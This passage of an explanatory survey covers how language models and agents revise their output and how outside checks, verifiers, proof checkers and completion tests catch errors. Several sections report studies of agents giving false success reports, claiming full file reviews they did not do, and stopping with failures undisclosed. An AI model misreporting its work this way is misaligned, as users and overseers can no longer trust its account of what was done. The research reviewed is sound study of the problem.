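| Ordinary chain of thought | 50.5% |
| One step at a time, no correction | 67.8% |
| Thought-ICS, model checks itself | 63.8% |
| The same, with a safeguard | 71.5% |
| Thought-ICS with the oracle | 81.7% |

More than half of the 31-point gain with the oracle came before any correction. Part of this early gain may be an artifact of the length limits. Ordinary solutions were limited to 2,048 tokens and may have been cut off before they were finished, while stepwise solutions could have up to 100 steps with at least 150 tokens available for each.

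Correction lowered accuracy when the model had to check its own answers. Across all the models, the system corrected 6.2% of wrong answers but changed 10.9% of right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, correction would help only a model whose initial accuracy was below about 36%. A safeguard restores the first answer if the attempts run out, or if the model rejects an answer but can't find a faulty step in it. With this safeguard, correction raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points.

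### Erasing uncertain segments

Erasable reinforcement learning, the method in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, deletes uncertain reasoning before the answer is finished. During training, the model writes its reasoning in segments, by default eight of 1,024 tokens each. After each segment, the software measures how uncertain the model was about its tokens, mainly from their average entropy. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the software deletes the segment and the model writes another from the same prefix. The threshold rises with each attempt, and after five deletions the software keeps the next segment regardless of its uncertainty.

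The researchers trained two Qwen3 models and compared them with models trained by other forms of reinforcement learning. The table shows each model's average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem, next to that of the competing method with the best overall average for that model.

| Test | 4B, SAPO | 4B, erasable | 8B, DAPO | 8B, erasable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 85.5% | 87.8% | 84.6% | 88.7% |
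| AIME 2024 | 47.5% | 50.6% | 53.8% | 57.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.4% | 43.3% | 41.4% | 44.8% |
| AIME 2026 | 44.5% | 48.5% | 50.8% | 51.3% |
| MATH-500 | 73.3% | 74.2% | 73.8% | 75.8% |
| Minerva | 24.2% | 25.6% | 23.9% | 25.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 61.5% | 63.9% | 63.7% | 65.4% |
| Average | 53.4% | 56.3% | 56.0% | 58.4% |

The paper's headline gains of 5.3% and 6.5% are relative improvements over SAPO. In percentage points, the gains over the best competitor are 2.9 and 2.4. They are consistent across the seven tests, though all of these are in mathematics.

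Allowing five deletions per segment instead of one raised the 8B model's AIME 2024 score from 54.3% to 57.5%. Segments of 512 tokens gave the best results. Much longer segments delayed the check, and shorter ones may have broken up coherent reasoning. But entropy measures uncertainty rather than error, so the software would keep a confident mistake and might erase a correct step that the model was uncertain about.

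### How diffusion models write

A diffusion language model fills many positions in parallel and takes several passes over the text.

*NAVIRA* (2026) describes the basic procedure for masked diffusion. During training, the software replaces some of a text's tokens with a mask token, and the network learns to predict the originals from the text on both sides. To generate text, the software starts with a row of masks. In each pass, the network gives token probabilities for every masked position, and the software fills some of those positions, until no masks remain.

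Predicting several tokens in one pass is faster but can cause errors, because the network's prediction for each position doesn't take into account which tokens the software will put in the others. *BackPlay* (2026) explains that each token may be plausible alone and still conflict with its neighbors.

Suppose a model has to complete "17 + 25 =" with two digits, each a separate token. The probabilities in this example are invented.

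| Pass | Text afterwards | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 17 + 25 = \_ \_ | Both digits are masks |
| 1 | 17 + 25 = 3 2 | "3" has probability 0.50 and "4" has 0.45, so the software fills in "3"; "2" has 0.90 |
| 2 | 17 + 25 = \_ 2 | With "2" in place, "3" falls to 0.05, so the software masks it again |
| 3 | 17 + 25 = 4 2 | "4" now has probability 0.94 |

The slip was a forgotten carry, and the final text contains no sign of it.

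A plain masked diffusion model could not have made the repair in the second pass. It never changes a token after filling it in, so it would have kept "32". *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) lists this as a weakness of such models and trains a model that can replace a token without masking it first.

### Choosing which tokens to revise

An early method, ReMDM, masks filled tokens again at random. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) explains that any token can become a mask again at any step. This gives the model another chance to correct its mistakes, but it may also replace correct tokens with wrong ones. Another method, PRISM, adds a small component to the network and trains it to predict whether each token is correct.

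The method in *Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026) uses the model's own probabilities to detect suspect tokens, as in the arithmetic example, and needs no extra training. Using the same detection method throughout, Yao found that masking a suspect token and predicting it again later gave better results than replacing it immediately. This is probably because a wrong token gives its neighbors misleading context, whereas a mask is neutral.

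However, low probability can be misleading, because a correct token may look improbable if it conflicts with a wrong one next to it. In the example, a model that gave the "3" a high probability might have changed the "2" instead.

### DiffusionGemma and its competitors

DiffusionGemma generates text in blocks of 256 tokens. Each block starts as random tokens instead of masks, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). In each pass, the network proposes a token for every position, and the software keeps the high-confidence proposals and replaces the others with new random tokens. A block takes about 12 passes on average.

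Engels and colleagues observed a correction during this process. They asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to put the answer before the reasoning. By the fourth step, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning, which gave 8, and changed the answer to match. An autoregressive model would have had to commit to an answer before writing the reasoning.

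The model sometimes settled on a wrong answer before the reasoning was complete and then failed to change it. This often happened when the right answer had a different number of tokens, so the rest of the text would have had to shift. Once a block is complete, it joins the prefix and the model can't revise it, so any mistake left in it is as permanent as one in ordinary generation.

Developers have adopted diffusion mainly for its speed. DiffusionGemma writes about 1,500 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip, and O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, advertise generation up to four times as fast. According to the technical report, the model performs worse than Gemma 4, the autoregressive model it came from. The report's speed comparisons use one request at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle when the model is autoregressive, so the advantage is probably smaller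 when a server handles many requests together.

*Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) reports better results from a hybrid called Uno, which uses diffusion to draw several tokens at once from an autoregressive model's probabilities. Uno runs up to three times as fast as the model it builds on. With 8 billion parameters, it outperformed the 26-billion-parameter DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model, on every test of tool use, coding and long texts. But Uno preserves the autoregressive model's distribution over texts, including its mistakes, so it doesn't add an ability to revise.

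### Deciding what to change and when to stop

Every one of these systems needs a signal that something is wrong and a rule for when to stop revising.

| System | What triggers a revision | When revision ends |
|---|---|---|
| Backspace | The model produces a backspace token | The model produces the end token |
| Reset | The model produces a reset token | Normally after one reset |
| Thought-ICS | The model or an oracle rejects the answer | The check accepts an answer, the model finds no faulty step, or attempts run out |
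| Erasable reinforcement learning | High uncertainty in a segment | Uncertainty falls below the threshold, or attempts run out |
| DiffusionGemma | High uncertainty about a token | Predictions are confident and stable, or 48 passes are complete |

Only the oracle tests whether an answer is right. The other signals come from the same network that made the mistake. If the model in the arithmetic example had remained confident in "32" after the first pass, it would have kept that answer no matter how many passes it had left. More passes help only if the new context changes the model's predictions, as the reasoning about square numbers did.

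### What revision costs

A backspace takes little computation because the software only has to drop the last token's results from the cache. Changing a token in the middle takes more because the network has to recompute everything after it. DiffusionGemma recomputes its whole block in every pass and caches the block only when it is complete. This is practical for 256 tokens but would take far more computation for a long document.

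Discarded text also takes time to generate. In the safety tests of the reset token, users would have waited an extra second on average for the first word of the final answer, and the system produced about 12% less usable text per second. Slightly lowering the reset token's score removed most of this slowdown and kept a similar level of safety. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests, so the slowdown there would be small.

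When the model can revise its output, a chat product that streams text has to hold it back until it is final or remove words the user may already have read. Waiting for a whole block or answer avoids retractions but delays the first word. Deletion is more limited for agents, because removing a tool call that has already run from the prefix doesn't unsend an email or restore a deleted file.

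## Checks from outside the generator

If software runs a faulty program that a model wrote, the error message adds information to the prefix that the model might not have produced by rereading its code. An outside check can also help by judging an answer without continuing from the text that led to the mistake. For example, GPT-4 recognized most of its own false claims in a new conversation. A calculator helps the toy model in both ways, because it returns 4 for "2 × 2" even if the model has already written "five".

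### What passing a check establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The program obeys the rules of its language | Most of what the program does |
| Unit tests | The program gave the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, or the expected results themselves |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement may not say what its author meant |
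| Citation check | The source exists and supports the claim | The source |
| Verifier model | Another model judged the answer correct | That judgment |
| Step verifier | A model judged each step correct | Any of those judgments |

A compiler can rule out certain faults in every possible run of a program, but a program that adds up a bill incorrectly will usually still compile. Unit tests check what the program computes, but only on inputs that somebody chose. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete". However, its code skipped the indexes whenever a table already had a certain kind of key, a case the tests hadn't covered.

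Tests can also reject correct work. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) cites a review of SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, in which annotators flagged 61.1% of sampled tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions.

For factual claims, software can retrieve documents and compare the answer with them. Checking that a cited source exists is easy to automate, but deciding whether it supports the claim usually takes a person or another model. A model used for this can fail in the same ways as other verifier models, and it may share the generator's misconceptions if it learned from similar text.

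A verifier that scores each step can show where a solution went wrong, so the software can restart from that point, as in Tyen and colleagues' tests. But scoring more steps creates more chances for false alarms. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, it will reject about 45% of correct 30-step solutions.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem and the software lets it try eight times. With a perfect checker, the software fails only if all eight attempts are wrong, so it finds a correct answer with probability

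$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$$

This assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model always solves 30% of problems and never solves the rest, trying again achieves nothing.

Now suppose the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 30 are right and the checker accepts 27 of them. It also accepts 7 of the 70 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability 27/34, or about 79%. In general, if $p$ is the solve rate, $a$ the share of right answers accepted and $b$ the share of wrong answers accepted, then

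$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If the software returns the first accepted answer out of eight attempts, the user gets a right answer about 77% of the time, a wrong one about 20% of the time, and no answer the rest of the time. With more attempts, the user would get no answer less often, but an accepted answer would still be right only 79% of the time.

The same checker is less trustworthy on harder problems because more of the answers it checks are wrong. Throughout this table, it accepts 90% of right answers.

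| Solve rate | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 79% |
| 30% | 1% | 97% |
| 5% | 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 1% | 83% |

Requiring an answer to pass two checks raises the 79% to 97% if the checker's errors are independent, but the second check adds nothing if the checker accepts the same wrong answers every time.

### A proof writer trained with a verifier

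*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used repeated checking on mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Comparing final answers doesn't work here, because many problems ask only for a proof, and a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

The researchers first trained a verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier had to list a proof's faults and then score it. Its reward was higher the closer its score was to the mathematicians' score.

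The verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. The team therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. Adding its judgment to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its proof scores less accurate.

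Next came the proof writer, or generator. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded it for both parts:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

The model receives a reward of 0.24 for a fundamentally flawed proof if it assesses the proof accurately, and no reward if it calls the proof perfect. Xiong and colleagues' self-checking model had no such incentive to assess its work accurately during reinforcement learning.

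As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot. The researchers labeled the new proofs by running the verifier many times on each one and using the meta-verifier to confirm any faults. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely.

For the hardest problems, the finished model searches like this:

1. It writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times.
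2. The software keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its reports, preferring those that found faults.
3. The model writes a revised proof for each pair, up to 512 in all, and these join the pool.
4. The process repeats until a proof passes all 64 checks or 16 rounds are complete.

Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks is a demanding rule. If a verifier accepted correct proofs 90% of the time, with independent errors, a given correct proof would pass all 64 only about once in 850 tries. For the proof to pass all 64 half the time, the verifier would have to accept it in about 99% of checks.

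Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition whose best human score that year was 90. The same model wrote and checked the proofs in this search, so the verifier didn't have to be a separate network. But it had learned to check proofs by training on mathematicians' scores, and it checked each proof many times, starting afresh each time.

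### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

A proof checker doesn't depend on this kind of judgment. In Lean, a widely used one, a core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The hard part is writing a proof in enough detail for the kernel to check.

In August 2026, Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive integers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. They followed a published version of Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s, and one researcher occasionally suggested priorities. In earlier attempts, the agents had lost track of the project and stopped coordinating effectively. They succeeded on a platform that kept a shared map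 of how the theorems depended on one another.

In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked whether a statement was true before other agents tried to prove it. One reviewer passed a false lemma after arguing through a case, and another agent found a counterexample by computation. Such mistakes could only waste time, because Lean would not accept a proof of a false lemma.

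The platform marked the theorem as proved after checking each of the 29,511 theorems separately, assuming that the theorems each one relied on were true. The team therefore recompiled everything as a single project, which would fail if any gap remained or if the proof used any axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Another tool confirmed that the proof established the intended statement and ran it through the kernel again. An independently written kernel also accepted every declaration.

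Checking the axioms matters because a proof can rely on software outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug in how Lean extracted part of a string. For one unusual request, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code gave the whole original string. This implied that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The bogus proof got Lean's blue checkmarks, but a list of its axioms showed an extra one that amounts to trusting the compiler. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

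None of these tools can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The risk of a mismatch is small for Fermat's theorem, because a mathematician can read its one-line statement. The risk is larger when a statement relies on many new definitions. Auguste Poiroux, who worked on another AI-assisted formalization, says in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025) that the team checked the critical statements by hand.

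Even in the Fermat project, readers can mistake what the intermediate theorems prove. The project's versions of results by Ribet, Mazur and others cover only the special cases the proof needs, and its documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

### Good feedback, wrong answers

A check can find an error without the model being able to fix it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Feedback Friction* by giving models unusually good feedback. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, using the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. The software hid the correct answer if it appeared in the explanation. The model being tested then tried again, up to ten attempts in all.

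Detailed feedback helped models much more than the short message "the answer is wrong". With detailed feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the 2024 AIME, 26.7 percentage points higher than with the short message. But every model leveled off below its target, the accuracy it would have reached if it had used all the sound feedback it received. Even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below the target on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA.

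GPQA questions are multiple choice with four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt. Instead, the researchers saw models return to the same one or two options. When software sampled 25 answers and discarded those already known to be wrong, accuracy improved but still fell short of the target.

Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the errors that two Claude 3.7 models never fixed to "feedback resistance", with the share ranging from 62.8% to 100% depending on the test. Some of these failures could reflect a lack of ability rather than stubbornness, just as a student can understand a correct hint and still be unable to finish the problem. The researchers found no link between resistance and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of steps required. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, so current models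 may use feedback better.

### Tests that an agent must pass before finishing

An agent's loop normally ends when the model writes a response without a tool call. A completion test adds a condition:

```
if response contains no tool call:
    result = run the completion test

    if result is a pass:                  # <== COMPLETION TEST
        return response as the final result

    add the reasons for failure to conversation
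```

The agent then continues with the reasons in its prefix. A turn or cost limit is still necessary, because the agent may never pass.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) describes a test for agents that look up and combine data. The agent has to link each part of its answer to a record of a tool call. Software then checks that the record exists, that the call succeeded, and that it concerned the right item and date. It also repeats any calculation. If the agent reports a total for March but cites data from April, it can't finish.

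In 66 runs that started with incomplete evidence, agents subject to the test never finished with an unsupported answer, while agents with the ordinary controller Liu used for comparison did so 40 times. The test didn't reduce the number of tasks agents completed properly, but it used about 4,650 more tokens per run. A language model acting as critic did worse, letting through 18 unsupported answers and blocking 21 of 66 runs that were ready to finish.

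The tasks were artificial, and somebody had to specify in advance what a complete answer would contain. Liu also points out that the test compares the answer with the records, so it can't detect false data in the records.

### False reports of success

Without an outside test, a user can often rely only on the agent's own report that a task is done. Zeng and colleagues gave nine recent models 69 long programming projects, each with 5 to 15 stages, and graded every stage with tests that were mostly hidden from the agents. In 52% of failed stages, the agent reported the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named specific failures and stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left.

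When an agent reported completion without naming a problem, the stage had still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all stages. These reports were more informative from some models than from others. Claude Opus 5.5 had failed 26% of the stages where it made such a report, compared with 43% of all its stages. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%.

Many agents tested their work, but their tests contained the same misunderstandings. An agent that misreads a specification will probably write a test that checks for the wrong behavior. In successful runs, agents more often compared the program with something independent, such as an official test suite or the original software.

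*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness when agents set up research papers' software on new machines. The five models succeeded on 7.8% to 51.0% of tasks. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent ended the run itself, often after checking something easier than the task required. For instance, importing a library without an error doesn't show that the paper's experiment will run.

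An agent can also misreport its own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, all small enough to fit in the context window. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of those runs, it falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the unread files.

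Agents that falsely claimed to have done a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Software can easily catch these false claims by comparing them with the log of tool calls.

Rates were lower in *CodeActionBench* (2026), a robotics test where agents claimed success on 15.0% to 34.2% of failed attempts, depending on the setup. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tested agents acting in physical or simulated surroundings, agents had made no measurable progress in 65% to 88% of the cases where they falsely reported success.

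### Working on after the task is done

Agents can also stop too late. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved an agent's code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. In successful runs by two open models, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the code was correct. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct solution by its ninth step and worked for ten more.

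The agent spent about half or more of these extra steps checking its work. The checks weren't necessarily wasted, because the agent had no access to the hidden tests and no other way to confirm that it had finished. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct solution, later edits broke the solution and the agent never repaired it.

*BAGEN* (2026) tested a rule that stops an agent when the model predicts that it can't finish the task. The rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but it also ended some runs that would have succeeded, which lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

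### When agents review one another

Each reviewing agent starts with its own prefix, so review by other agents might seem able to replace an outside test. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

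The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Catching 95% of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which already comes to $1,080 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Teams' programs caught far fewer cases than single agents' programs did. The three models with the largest gaps differed by 59, 36 and 35 percentage points, while two less capable models differed by 5 points or less.

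The researchers then required each programmer to get approval from a dedicated reviewer, another programmer or the manager. They also tried a group chat, and tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these changes reliably closed the gap.

In the records, teams ran the assembled program on real data less often than single agents did, and were less likely to notice harmful results or try to fix them, which may explain their lower scores. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each agent kept to its own part. Single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on average, but only about 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for these behaviors. In a second task, building a news recommender, the behaviors explained much less of the gap.

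The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the teams' average score by about 32 points, to slightly above that of single agents. A reviewer could only ask for changes to the part under review, but the safety lead had a reason to run the complete program and the authority to fix any problems it found.
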